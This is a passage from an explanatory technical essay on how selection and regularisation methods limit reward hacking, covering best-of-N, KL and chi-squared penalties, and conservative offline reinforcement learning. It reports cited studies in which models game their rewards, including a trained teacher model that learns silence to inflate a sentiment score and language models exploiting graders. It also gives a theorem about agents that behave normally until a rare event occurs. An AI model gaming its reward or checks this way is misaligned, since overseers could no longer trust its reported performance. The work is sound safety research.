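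More samples can also make the result worse. A candidate may win because it is good or because its proxy reward is too high, and candidates with inflated proxy rewards win more often as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, the expected true reward has at most one turning point as N increases. The expected true reward often rises and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

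Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found that best-of-N can do as well as any method if the base policy covers good answers thoroughly and N is tuned, but that it provably gets worse once N is too large. Their alternative stops optimizing for the score past a set point, so extra samples don't make it worse.

### Robot arms with a faulty checker

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-N on a robot arm in simulation. The 60 cases included handing over objects and placing them while avoiding obstacles and human hands, and the researchers ran each case ten times for every setting. The control policy, π0.5, proposed between 1 and 75 short sequences of movements. A checker predicted the result of each sequence over five control steps and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and progress.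 The arm carried out the top-scoring sequence, and then the process repeated.

A perfect checker made its predictions with the same simulator that ran the task. The imperfect checkers either misjudged object positions, typically by about 10 cm, or assumed that the arm responded more weakly or more strongly than it did. As N rose from 1 to 75, the perfect checker raised the share of attempts that finished the task safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. The imperfect checkers, taken together, improved these figures only to 47.0% and 9.1%.

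So on average, even a faulty checker did not make the arm less safe than no checking. In some groups of tasks, however, adding candidates made the arm less safe. On the hardest tasks involving human hands, with the checker that overestimated the arm's response, violations rose from 10% to 18% between N = 30 and N = 75, and safe completion fell from 82% to 70%. Khattar and colleagues picked out these groups after seeing the results, so these cases show that adding candidates can reduce safety, but not how often it does. The pattern in that group did persist when they increased the repetitions to 18.

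The density-ratio ceiling offered little protection here because it allowed a movement to become up to 75 times as likely at each decision, and an attempt could involve 40 decisions. The arm's safety depended mostly on the checker.

Khattar and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of unsafe choice by the arm. In an accepted unsafe choice, the checker predicted a violation, but progress on the task outweighed the penalty. In a missed unsafe choice, the checker wrongly predicted no violation. To isolate the misses, they took recorded decisions made with noisy object positions and excluded every candidate the checker predicted to be unsafe. The number of decisions that still led to an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Misses also rose in separate runs, from 17 to 50 when the checker modeled the arm as too weak and from 16 to 42 when it modeled the arm as too strong.

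A designer can make the checker accept fewer unsafe choices by giving safety more weight, but no rule based on the checker's own predictions can eliminate them. If the score omits a harm, as the truck's score omits collisions, even a checker that predicts every movement perfectly gives no warning of it.

### Softer selection

The top score is the most likely to be an overestimate, so a selector can rely on it less. Soft best-of-N picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(β × score). At β = 0 it chooses at random, which reproduces the base policy, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Khattar and colleagues tried four values of β with 75 candidates. The table compares ordinary best-of-N with the soft setting they highlighted for each type of error.

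| Checker's error | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft | Violations, top score | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy object positions (β = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm assumed too weak (β = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm assumed too strong (β = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

The gains were modest, and no single value of β was best for every error on both measures. Very soft selection, with β = 0.5, lost most of the checker's benefit. Refitting the weights on safety and progress helped slightly when the checker assumed too strong an arm, but raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1% when it assumed too weak an arm. With noisy object positions, refitting set the weight on safety to zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

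Choosing β well requires measuring true performance to some extent. Khalaf and colleagues calibrate it on a sample of outputs with known true rewards. In one test on language models, the proxy reward was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Tuned soft selection earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once there were about 50 candidates. Designers cannot calibrate β this way for a harm they don't know exists.

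Choosing q or N raises the same difficulty. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) sets the ceiling on the density ratio using a safe policy's past behaviour and the level of risk the user will tolerate. The method needs a record of which past actions broke a safety constraint, so it can set a ceiling for logged collisions and spills but not for a loosening gas fitting that nobody inspected.

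## How much deviation does a KL penalty allow?

A KL penalty is the usual way to keep a trained policy near its base policy. Developers of language models adopted it to stop their models from exploiting errors in the reward, although *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training omits it. A quantilizer caps the density ratio of every action, but a KL penalty depends only on the average logarithm of that ratio. It therefore restricts rare actions much less, which matters because omitting a precaution is usually a rare action at first.

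### The objective and its solution

A KL-regularised agent maximises

average proxy reward − λ × KL divergence from the base policy,

where λ is a positive weight that acts as a price for each nat of divergence. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give this as the standard objective for training language models on human preferences.

Let R(a) be the proxy reward of action a, and let π(a) and D(a) be its probabilities under the new policy and the base policy. At the best policy, R(a) − λ ln(π(a)/D(a)) must be the same for every action. If one action had a higher value than another, the agent could gain by moving a little probability towards it. Solving for π(a) gives

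π(a) = D(a) × exp(R(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each base probability is multiplied by an exponential of reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the fact that Z cancels when we compare two actions: their relative odds are the base odds times exp(difference in reward / λ).

At the blind corner, the base odds of going fast are 1 to 999, and going fast earns four cents more. The truck goes fast on 0.7% of passages if λ is 2 cents per nat, 5% if it is 1 cent, and 75% if it is half a cent. Going fast becomes the more likely choice once λ falls below about 0.58 cents.

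Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving λ. If designers raised the truck's reward for the same four seconds to eight cents, a truck with λ = 1 cent would go fast on 75% of passages instead of 5%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would still go fast on 1% of passages.

### A price or a cap

With a fixed λ, the agent diverges until going further would add more penalty than reward. With a KL budget, it maximises reward while keeping the divergence within a set limit. The best policy still has the exponential form, but λ takes whatever value brings the divergence to that limit, so raising the reward no longer increases the deviation. Many engineers combine the two approaches. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that training programs often adjust λ during training to keep the divergence near a target.

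Cohen and colleagues found it hard to set a fixed weight for the KL penalty in their experiments. Once the agent discovered a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything useful. They switched to a KL budget and built the policy network so that the policy could not exceed it.

### How far can a rare act rise?

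Suppose the base policy takes some action with probability p₀, and training raises this to p. The cheapest way to do so, in nats, is to scale down all the other actions by the same factor. The divergence is then

KL = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

A KL budget of 0.1 nats lets the frequency of an act rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 4 in 100. A budget of 1 nat allows 22 in 100, and 2.3 nats allows about 43 in 100.

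At that point the density ratio for going fast is about 430, but its logarithm is only 6.1. The truck goes fast on 43% of passages, and the log ratio is slightly negative on the rest, so the average is 2.3. A limit on the average log ratio can therefore allow a very large density ratio.

A simple bound follows from the formula. The terms other than p ln(1/p₀) can lower the total by at most ln 2, so a budget of B nats guarantees only that

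p ≤ (B + ln 2) / ln(1/p₀).

The protection improves very slowly, with the logarithm of the act's rarity. If the experts went fast once in a million passages instead of once in 1,000, the same 2.3 nats would still allow the policy to go fast in 20 of every 100.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 diverges by at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so it would satisfy this budget while going fast only once in 100 passages. If each fast passage causes $0.10 of expected harm, the KL-limited truck can cause $0.043 of expected harm per passage, 43 times as much as the quantilizer.

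Designers could hold the truck to 1 in 100 with a cap of 0.014 nats per passage. But a cap that tight would also restrict harmless changes. If the experts used two aisles equally often, the truck could take the quicker one at most about 58% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could take it every time.

### One passage or a whole year

The figures so far apply the cap to each passage. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) defines the divergence over a whole sequence as the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so a small allowance per step can add up to a large total. If a truck's policy diverges by 2.3 nats on each of 20,000 passages a year, the truck goes fast about 8,600 times and the total divergence is 46,000 nats.

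If the 2.3 nats must cover the whole year, the truck saves the most time by spreading them evenly, going fast about 30 times instead of the experts' 20. This gains it only about 40 cents. But the total budget also limits harm that builds up slowly. Suppose again that 100 fast passages in a year would loosen a gas fitting. The experts essentially never make that many, and the bound for rare acts applies to the whole year as if it were one action. So no policy within the budget could loosen the fitting in more than about 3 years out of 100, even if nobody knew the fitting existed. The quantilizer that treated each passage separately was almost certain to loosen it.

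### When the base policy only approximates the experts

These calculations assume that the base policy matches the demonstrators. Cohen and colleagues found two problems that arise when it is only a model of them.

KL divergence lacks the triangle inequality, which for ordinary distances guarantees that two points close to a third are fairly close to each other. Suppose the experts never go fast, but the base policy does so 1 time in 1,000 because of a cloning error. The experts diverge from the base policy by only 0.001 nats. A truck that drives exactly like the base policy has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the experts, because it sometimes does something they never do. More demonstrations do not remove the problem. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves that cloning error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, but it measures the error from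 the experts to the clone, which is the direction that stays small here.

The other problem arises in situations the demonstrations never contained. In Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the base policy is an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrators. Each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its initial weight. For any hypothesis that fits the recordings, a second can make the same predictions until an event that has never happened, such as a power cut, and then predict that the demonstrators will pursue the proxy reward by any means. Both fit the recordings equally well. If the added clause takes 20 bits to describe, the imitator must give the second hypothesis at least about a millionth of the weight of the first.

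An agent can exploit this by behaving normally until the power fails, then following the second hypothesis for the rest of its life. This adds a total KL divergence of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats. Any higher KL limit therefore permits nearly maximal proxy reward, however careful the demonstrators were. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

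They do not conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure. If an outcome is impossible under the base policy, it stays impossible under any policy with a finite KL divergence from it. Total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, is worse because capping it lets only the reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the base policy is perfect.

### A teacher who says nothing

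To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available model, wrote the student's lines and served as the base policy for the teacher. A second model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment. The conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

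With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more scored replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget on the first few turns, because once the transcript contained several silences, the base policy predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher could not force silence every time, but it used almost the whole budget trying to establish the pattern.

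GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the policy with less optimisation.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base policy against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Longer conversations lowered the divergence per token, but empty replies stayed about as frequent with 10 nats of total divergence and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise engineers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token. They also doubt that even 1 in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from had a teacher who kept answering with silence. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the trained teacher had probably moved more than 10 nats from real human behaviour while staying within 10 nats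 of Mixtral's imitation of it.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not directly confirm the theorem, because nobody can run the idealised imitator and the trained teacher's silence was bad but not catastrophic. The theorem also depends on high-reward strategies being simple for the imitator to describe, which the experiment did not test. The sample was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had not learned to earn much reward. Still, the experiment showed the main mechanism, in which the agent incurred a one-time KL penalty to enter an unusual but simple pattern and then continued it with little further penalty. Their proposed remedy, a pessimistic imitator that asks for help when unsure, has no practical version yet.

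### Base policies that are too sure of themselves

An imitator can also make the opposite mistake and be too certain. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict an expert's action along with a margin of uncertainty. On a task where a simulated hand opened a door, the margin was small near the demonstrations and shrank almost to zero away from them, where the network had the least data to learn from.

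A small margin makes the KL penalty enormous. For two bell-shaped distributions with a given difference between their averages, the penalty for that difference is

(difference in averages)² / (2 × base policy's variance).

If the base policy gives a truck's speed at an unfamiliar corner a mean of 5 km/h and a standard deviation of 1 km/h, shifting the mean to 3 km/h carries a KL penalty of 2 nats. With a standard deviation of 0.1 km/h, the penalty is 200 nats, even if the truck has good reason to slow down for an unfamiliar hazard. Rudner and colleagues traced slow and unstable learning to this effect. They largely fixed it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data.

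In situations without demonstrations, how tightly a KL penalty constrains the learned policy depends on how the cloned network extrapolates. The same penalty could allow a dangerous shortcut in one unfamiliar corridor and forbid a sensible precaution in another.

### Rewards with extreme errors

Kwa and colleagues examine a different weakness, which remains even if the base policy is perfect. They treat the proxy reward as true value plus an error, and ask how often the error is extreme. A distribution is light-tailed, like the bell curve, if the chance of exceeding a level t falls at least exponentially as t grows, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly.

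If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy. Suppose the chance that a reward exceeds t is 1/t³ under the base policy. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 1,000 adds about 1.5 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in a million also adds about 1.5, but the divergence is less than 0.00003 nats. With an exponential tail, the divergence for the same gain would stay near 1 nat.

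When true value is light-tailed, a policy that diverges very little from the experts can barely increase it. In the failure Kwa and colleagues describe, the policy therefore gets an enormous score with no real improvement, which wastes the training but doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. But their theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including losses from accidents. If a few rare accidents account for most of the expected loss under the experts, a small KL budget could allow a very large increase in that loss. A quantilizer would still keep the expected loss to at most 1/q times the experts' average.

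The truck's proxy reward cannot fail in the way Kwa and colleagues describe, because it is never more than four cents a passage. They looked for heavy tails in two reward models for language, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts generated by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring nonsense also found little to exploit. Using the search's best result 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

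They also proved a result in favour of KL penalties. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit. The result depends heavily on independence, which Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate. A truck's reward violates it because the harm the reward leaves out comes from the same act that earns the four cents.

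### The chi-squared alternative

The chi-squared divergence (χ²) averages the density ratio itself, without the logarithm, and subtracts 1. For an act that rises from p₀ to p, while the other actions shrink in proportion, it equals

χ² = (p − p₀)² / (p₀(1 − p₀)).

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 never exceeds a χ² of 9. The table shows how often a policy could take a rare act under each of three limits that this quantilizer always meets.

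| Limit | Experts do it once in 1,000 times | Experts do it once in 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | 1% | 0.001% |
| χ² at most 9 | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| KL at most 2.3 nats | 43% | 20% |

Under the χ² limit, the permitted rate of a very rare act is roughly proportional to the square root of its rate among the demonstrators. The limit therefore protects against such acts much better than a KL limit does, but less well than a quantilizer.

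Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, proposed adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to R, the largest density ratio under KL alone can reach about exp(R/λ). With both penalties, it is at most a constant times 1 + R/λ. For a range of four cents and a λ of half a cent, exp(R/λ) is nearly 3,000 and 1 + R/λ is 9. Huang and colleagues also proved that their method learns a policy nearly as good as any that the data cover well. This guarantee addresses errors from estimating the reward with too few human comparisons, but not harm that the people making the comparisons never see.

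Laidlaw and colleagues derived a guarantee for rewards that leave something out. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the base policy's behaviour, and let G be the gain in proxy reward. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, they proved that

gain in true reward ≥ (G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r,

provided r is positive. Engineers who maximise the right-hand side can tell that the true reward has improved whenever it is above zero, as long as they know r.

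Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpened this. They train the policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, which gives the bound

gain in true reward ≥ rG − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

With r = 0.8, G = 1 and χ² = 1.2, the first bound guarantees a gain of 0.43 standard deviations and the second 0.53. Across five simulated environments, their policies did better in the worst case than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and varied less when the correlation changed.

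Both guarantees depend on r, which is hard to know when a harm is missing from the records. Driving fast through the blind corner saves $0.04 but causes $0.10 of expected harm, so it raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The two rewards may still agree well across the whole warehouse, because saving time on an open aisle is usually good. A bound on the total true reward then lets the truck endanger people at one corner and make up the loss elsewhere, which negligence law would probably not accept.

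### Actions or situations?

Laidlaw and colleagues also changed the penalty to compare how much time the two policies spend in each situation, or taking each action there, instead of the usual comparison of action probabilities in each situation. This matters for the simulated insulin patients because a policy can give them only slightly less insulin at every dose, and their blood sugar can still drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

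The table gives the true reward (higher is better) for four of their tests. The policies dosed insulin, steered self-driving cars through traffic, set pandemic restrictions, and wrote text that a larger reward model scored.

| Penalty | Insulin (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −599.0 | −57.4 | −29.6 | 9.2 |
| Base policy, for comparison | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.3 | 16.4 |
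| KL, actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.2 | 16.8 |
| χ², actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.3 | 16.9 |
| KL, situations and actions | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.7 | same as for actions |
| χ², situations and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.2 | same as for actions |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented a collapse in all four tests, but in the insulin test it left patients only about as well off as under the copied program. Comparing situations brought a large improvement there, and switching from KL to χ² added only a little. For these results, the experimenters chose the best of a range of penalty strengths by looking at the true reward, which designers cannot do if they do not know what their reward leaves out.

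### Where KL regularisation works well

KL penalties have worked well when the reward is right and the difficulty is learning to earn it. Rudner and colleagues credit them with solving control tasks that standard reinforcement learning had not, and with needing far less practice. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves that if the experts are close to optimal, regularising towards their cloned behaviour reduces the practice needed roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations.

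A KL penalty also helps when the reward is imperfect. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), language models trained on an ordinary proxy reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one. The penalty became unnecessary, and slightly harmful, only with a reward model designed to give unfamiliar answers low scores.

The right strength for a KL penalty is hard to choose. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a language model that learned to exploit its grader in 49.8% of cases when trained without a penalty. A strong KL penalty suppressed this, but it also kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's, so the training achieved little. *MONA* (2025), which studies agents that plan over many steps, notes that the right strength is hard to judge when overseers cannot detect the exploitation. A small divergence is not enough reassurance either, because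 a policy can concentrate on a flaw that lies close to the base policy (Wahi, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026).

One response is to look for the flaw before training. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that resembles the blind corner. The base policy rarely produces bad outputs, but the proxy scores them slightly higher than good ones. Because these errors are so rare, the proxy looks nearly accurate when checked on typical outputs. KL-regularised training then makes the bad outputs dominate once the penalty is weak enough. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is bad and the bad outputs come in many varieties, experts who review typical outputs need to label roughly 1,000 times as many outputs as there are varieties to see most of the varieties.

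Dandapanthula and colleagues instead have experts label outputs that an optimised policy would probably favour, and use the labels to correct the proxy before the final training. In their model, the number of labels needed then depends mainly on the number of varieties and hardly at all on their rarity. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the proxy with these labels reduced reward hacking, whereas using labels on typical outputs did not. For the truck, this would mean showing a safety inspector the fast passages that training favours instead of a random sample. The inspector would recognise the danger at the blind corner, but would probably miss the loosening gas fitting.

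## How much deviation does conservative offline reinforcement learning allow?

A policy trained only on a fixed dataset may prefer actions whose rewards it has badly misjudged for lack of evidence. Researchers developed conservative offline reinforcement learning to address this problem. Its methods restrict the policy where data are sparse, and most allow more deviation where data are plentiful. This works well when bad choices earn low recorded rewards. But a large dataset can show how much time a truck saves by cornering fast and still contain no collisions, so the policy may learn to corner fast without accounting for the risk.

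### Why untried actions look too good

Most of these methods learn a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. This value estimates the total reward, present and future, from taking the action and then following the policy. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ × Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the situation that came next, a′ is the action the new policy would take there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

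The record contains r and s′, but it may not contain a′, because the new policy may choose an action the experts never took. The network must then estimate the value of a′ from similar actions. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the policy tends to pick an overestimate because it chooses the action with the highest estimate. That overestimate becomes part of the target for the previous situation, so the error spreads backwards. According to *Improving TD3-BC* (2022), such errors can compound until learning collapses completely.

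Suppose ten untried actions are equally good and each guess of an action's value is typically off by 1 cent. The highest of the ten guesses will be about 1.5 cents too high on average. If this happens at every later step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the errors add up to about $1.50.

An agent that could act would try an action it overestimated, get a lower reward than expected and correct its estimate. An offline agent can't do this because it learns only from recorded data. If expert truck drivers took a corner at 3 to 8 km/h and saved time with each extra km/h, the network may predict that 20 km/h is better still, even though the truck would tip over at that speed.

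In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured how much value networks overestimate a policy's value, using three sets of recordings from a simulated one-legged robot. Even with the common safeguard of training two networks and using the lower estimate, the estimates exceeded the policy's true value by between 3.7 million and 26 trillion points.

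### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues' remedy, conservative Q-learning (CQL), changes how the network learns values. Training minimises

½ × squared prediction error + α × (average Q of the new policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions),

where α is a positive weight. The second term lowers the value of actions that the policy favours but the experts rarely took, and raises the value of actions in the record. On the same three sets of recordings, CQL's estimates were 7 to 43 points too low.

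Kumar and colleagues proved that, apart from errors in the network's approximation, the resulting policy maximises

total reward according to the record − α × total divergence from the base policy.

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the divergence here is the chi-squared divergence. CQL therefore has much the same effect as adding a chi-squared penalty to the reward.

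At the blind corner, where going fast earns four cents more, the best policy under this penalty raises the density ratio of going fast to about

1 + (4 cents) / (2α).

With α at 1 cent, the truck goes fast on 3 passages in 1,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the experts. At half a cent, it goes fast on 5 in 1,000. With KL penalties of the same weights, it went fast on 5% and 75% of passages. The learned policy multiplies the experts' rate by nearly the same factor however rare the act is, so with α at 1 cent, an act that the experts did once in a million passages would rise only to 3 in a million. Unlike a quantilizer's ceiling, this factor depends on the reward, and doubling the reward for the same four seconds would raise it from 3 to 5.

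This protection against rare acts is a side effect of CQL's penalty, which is meant to offset errors in estimating reward. Those errors shrink as the record grows, and Kumar and colleagues note that a very small α is enough when data are plentiful. Developers who follow this advice will relax the limit as they collect more data. With α at a hundredth of a cent, the truck would go fast on 20% of passages, even though the extra data might contain no information about collisions.

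### TD3+BC

A simpler method keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took an existing reinforcement learning algorithm called TD3 and added a behaviour cloning term, which gives the method its name, TD3+BC. The policy π picks one action in each situation and maximises the average of

w × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

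where a is the recorded action. The weight w is 2.5 divided by the average size of Q over the record. Because of this division, multiplying every reward by two leaves the policy unchanged.

Suppose a truck's speed can range from 0 to 10 km/h, the experts average 5 km/h, and the method rescales speeds to run from −1 to 1. If each extra km/h raises the estimated value by 1%, the truck drives about 0.3 km/h faster than the experts. At 10%, it drives about 3 km/h faster.

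The squared term measures how far an action is from the recorded one, not how rare it is. This suits smooth changes in speed or steering, but a small change can still be dangerous. If experts pass a pillar on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the action with the smallest average squared distance from theirs is to drive straight into the pillar.

TD3+BC roughly matched the best earlier method across 15 sets of simulated robot data, in less than half the computing time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as a simple and strong baseline. But Fujimoto and Gu found that with every offline method they tested, including their own, a policy's results varied greatly from one attempt to the next. Policies trained by acting in the simulator varied much less. A policy with an acceptable average could therefore still do very badly on some attempts, and Fujimoto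 and Gu questioned whether offline methods were ready for safety-critical work.

### Subtracting uncertainty

A more direct form of pessimism scores each action by

estimated reward − λ × uncertainty,

where the positive weight λ sets how much the uncertainty counts. An action with a high but doubtful estimate can then lose to an action with a lower but well-supported one.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) applied this idea to best-of-N sampling from a language model. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. They used the network's prediction error as the measure of uncertainty, because a large error means the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can score reliably.

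On school mathematics problems, choosing the answer the reward model scored highest out of 512 gave 71.5% correct, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer candidates. Subtracting the uncertainty from the score raised accuracy with 512 candidates to 81.1%. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy with the reward model alone fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%, and subtracting uncertainty raised the final figure to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the answer with the least uncertainty reached 22.1%. When a proxy reward is this unreliable, staying with familiar answers can be better than balancing familiarity against the reward.

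### Deviating only where the record has enough cases

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives an explicit rule for where a learned policy may deviate from the base policy. The method, SPIBB, counts how often each action occurs in each situation in the data. If an action occurs fewer than N times, the new policy must take it with the same probability as the base policy. The new policy may move all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that occur at least N times.

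A record of 100,000 passages through the blind corner contains about 100 fast ones. If N is 200, the truck must keep to the recorded rate of one fast passage in 1,000. If N is 50, it may go fast every time, which is a density ratio of 1,000. A record ten times as long would contain about 1,000 fast passages and remove the restriction even with N at 200. A quantilizer with a fixed q would have the same limit however long the record was.

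SPIBB also protects rare precautions. Suppose the experts stop to check the load once in 1,000 passages. If the data contain about 100 checks and N is 200, the new policy must check just as often. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may take rare actions less often than the base policy but not more often. It did better in most of their experiments, although it has no comparable guarantee. The variant would be worse for a truck rewarded only for saving time, because the policy could drop the checks.

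The guarantee builds on an earlier result for records in which every action is common. Let S be the number of situations, A the number of actions, V the largest possible total reward, ζ the loss that designers will tolerate and δ the chance of exceeding it. If every action occurs at least

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2 × S × A × 2ˢ / δ)

times in every situation, the policy that looks best on the record will do worse than the base policy by at most ζ, with probability 1 − δ. SPIBB has a guarantee of the same form, with a larger constant, even when some actions are rare.

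Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares with four actions. A perfect policy scored 0.6 and the base policy 0.4. To limit the loss to 0.1 with 95% confidence, the theorem's formula requires about 8 million examples of each action in each square. Their experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20 examples, so the evidence that SPIBB performs well comes from the tests, and the theorem adds little to it.

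Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random records for each setting. Ordinary offline learning fairly often produced catastrophic policies, even from large records, because a rare action with one or two lucky outcomes could look like the best choice. SPIBB almost always did at least as well as the base policy on the grid, even in the worst 1% of runs. On a simulated helicopter task, ordinary learning did worse than the base policy on average, while SPIBB did better. With N at 8 or more, SPIBB also beat the base policy in the worst tenth of runs.

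### Doing no worse than the recorded policy

Pessimism can itself lead a policy away from sensible expert behaviour. Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with a method that chose the policy with the best worst-case score. That policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were plentiful, and never went to the goal.

The worst case needs to be measured relative to the base policy. Suppose the record is consistent with two possibilities. The experts' route is worth 10 points in one and 2 in the other, while an alternative is worth 3 in both. The alternative has the better worst-case score, 3 against 2. But it could also score 7 points less than the experts' route, a risk the policy avoids by keeping to that route.

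Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built this comparison into a method called ATAC. A network called the critic looks for values that fit the record but make the new policy look as bad as possible beside the recorded one. It minimises

average of [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a)] + β × prediction error,

where a is again the recorded action and β sets how closely the values must fit the record. The policy trains to raise the first term. Because it could always copy the recorded behaviour and score zero, a fully trained policy never has to accept a negative worst case.

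Cheng and colleagues proved that the learned policy is no worse than the recorded one for any β of zero or more. Designers can start at zero, where the method only imitates, and raise β gradually. With limited data, the learned policy may be slightly worse than the recorded one, but this loss shrinks as data accumulate. The guarantee holds only if the networks can represent both the true values and the recorded policy.

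Human demonstrators may not meet that last condition. When trained on recordings of people controlling a simulated robot hand, neither ATAC nor any other offline method in the comparison matched the people's performance. On a pen-turning task, the recorded behaviour scored 207.8, ATAC's final policy 53.1 and a behaviour clone 34.4. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their networks could not represent how the people acted. CQL had earlier beaten cloning on this task, but a policy can beat a poor clone and still perform much worse than the demonstrators.

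The guarantee also covers only the recorded reward, so it gives no protection against collisions that the reward leaves out.

### A budget for losses

Instead of limiting actions, designers can limit how much reward an agent may lose while it learns. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied an agent that repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. Unlike the other methods here, this agent learns by trying things out. One option is the established default, and the agent must satisfy

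reward so far ≥ (1 − ε) × reward the default would have earned so far

at every moment, where ε is the fraction it may lose.

The difference between the two sides is a budget. If the default earns $1 a round and ε is 10%, each default round adds 10 cents. An untried option might earn nothing and use up 90 cents, so the agent can try one after nine default rounds. The algorithm from Wu and colleagues uses a low estimate of the budget and returns to the default whenever another option could overspend it. Wu and colleagues proved that this sacrifices much less learning than simply building up a large budget before trying anything new.

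This suits injuries less well than it suits sales, where a company may survive a bad week but not a bad month. If a truck earns 50 cents a passage and is allowed to lose 10% of that, its budget grows by 5 cents each time, and a single $1,000,000 collision would use up the budget from 20 million passages. The proofs also assume that rewards do not vary this widely. Under negligence law, careful driving on earlier passages does not excuse a careless one.

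### A million passages without a collision

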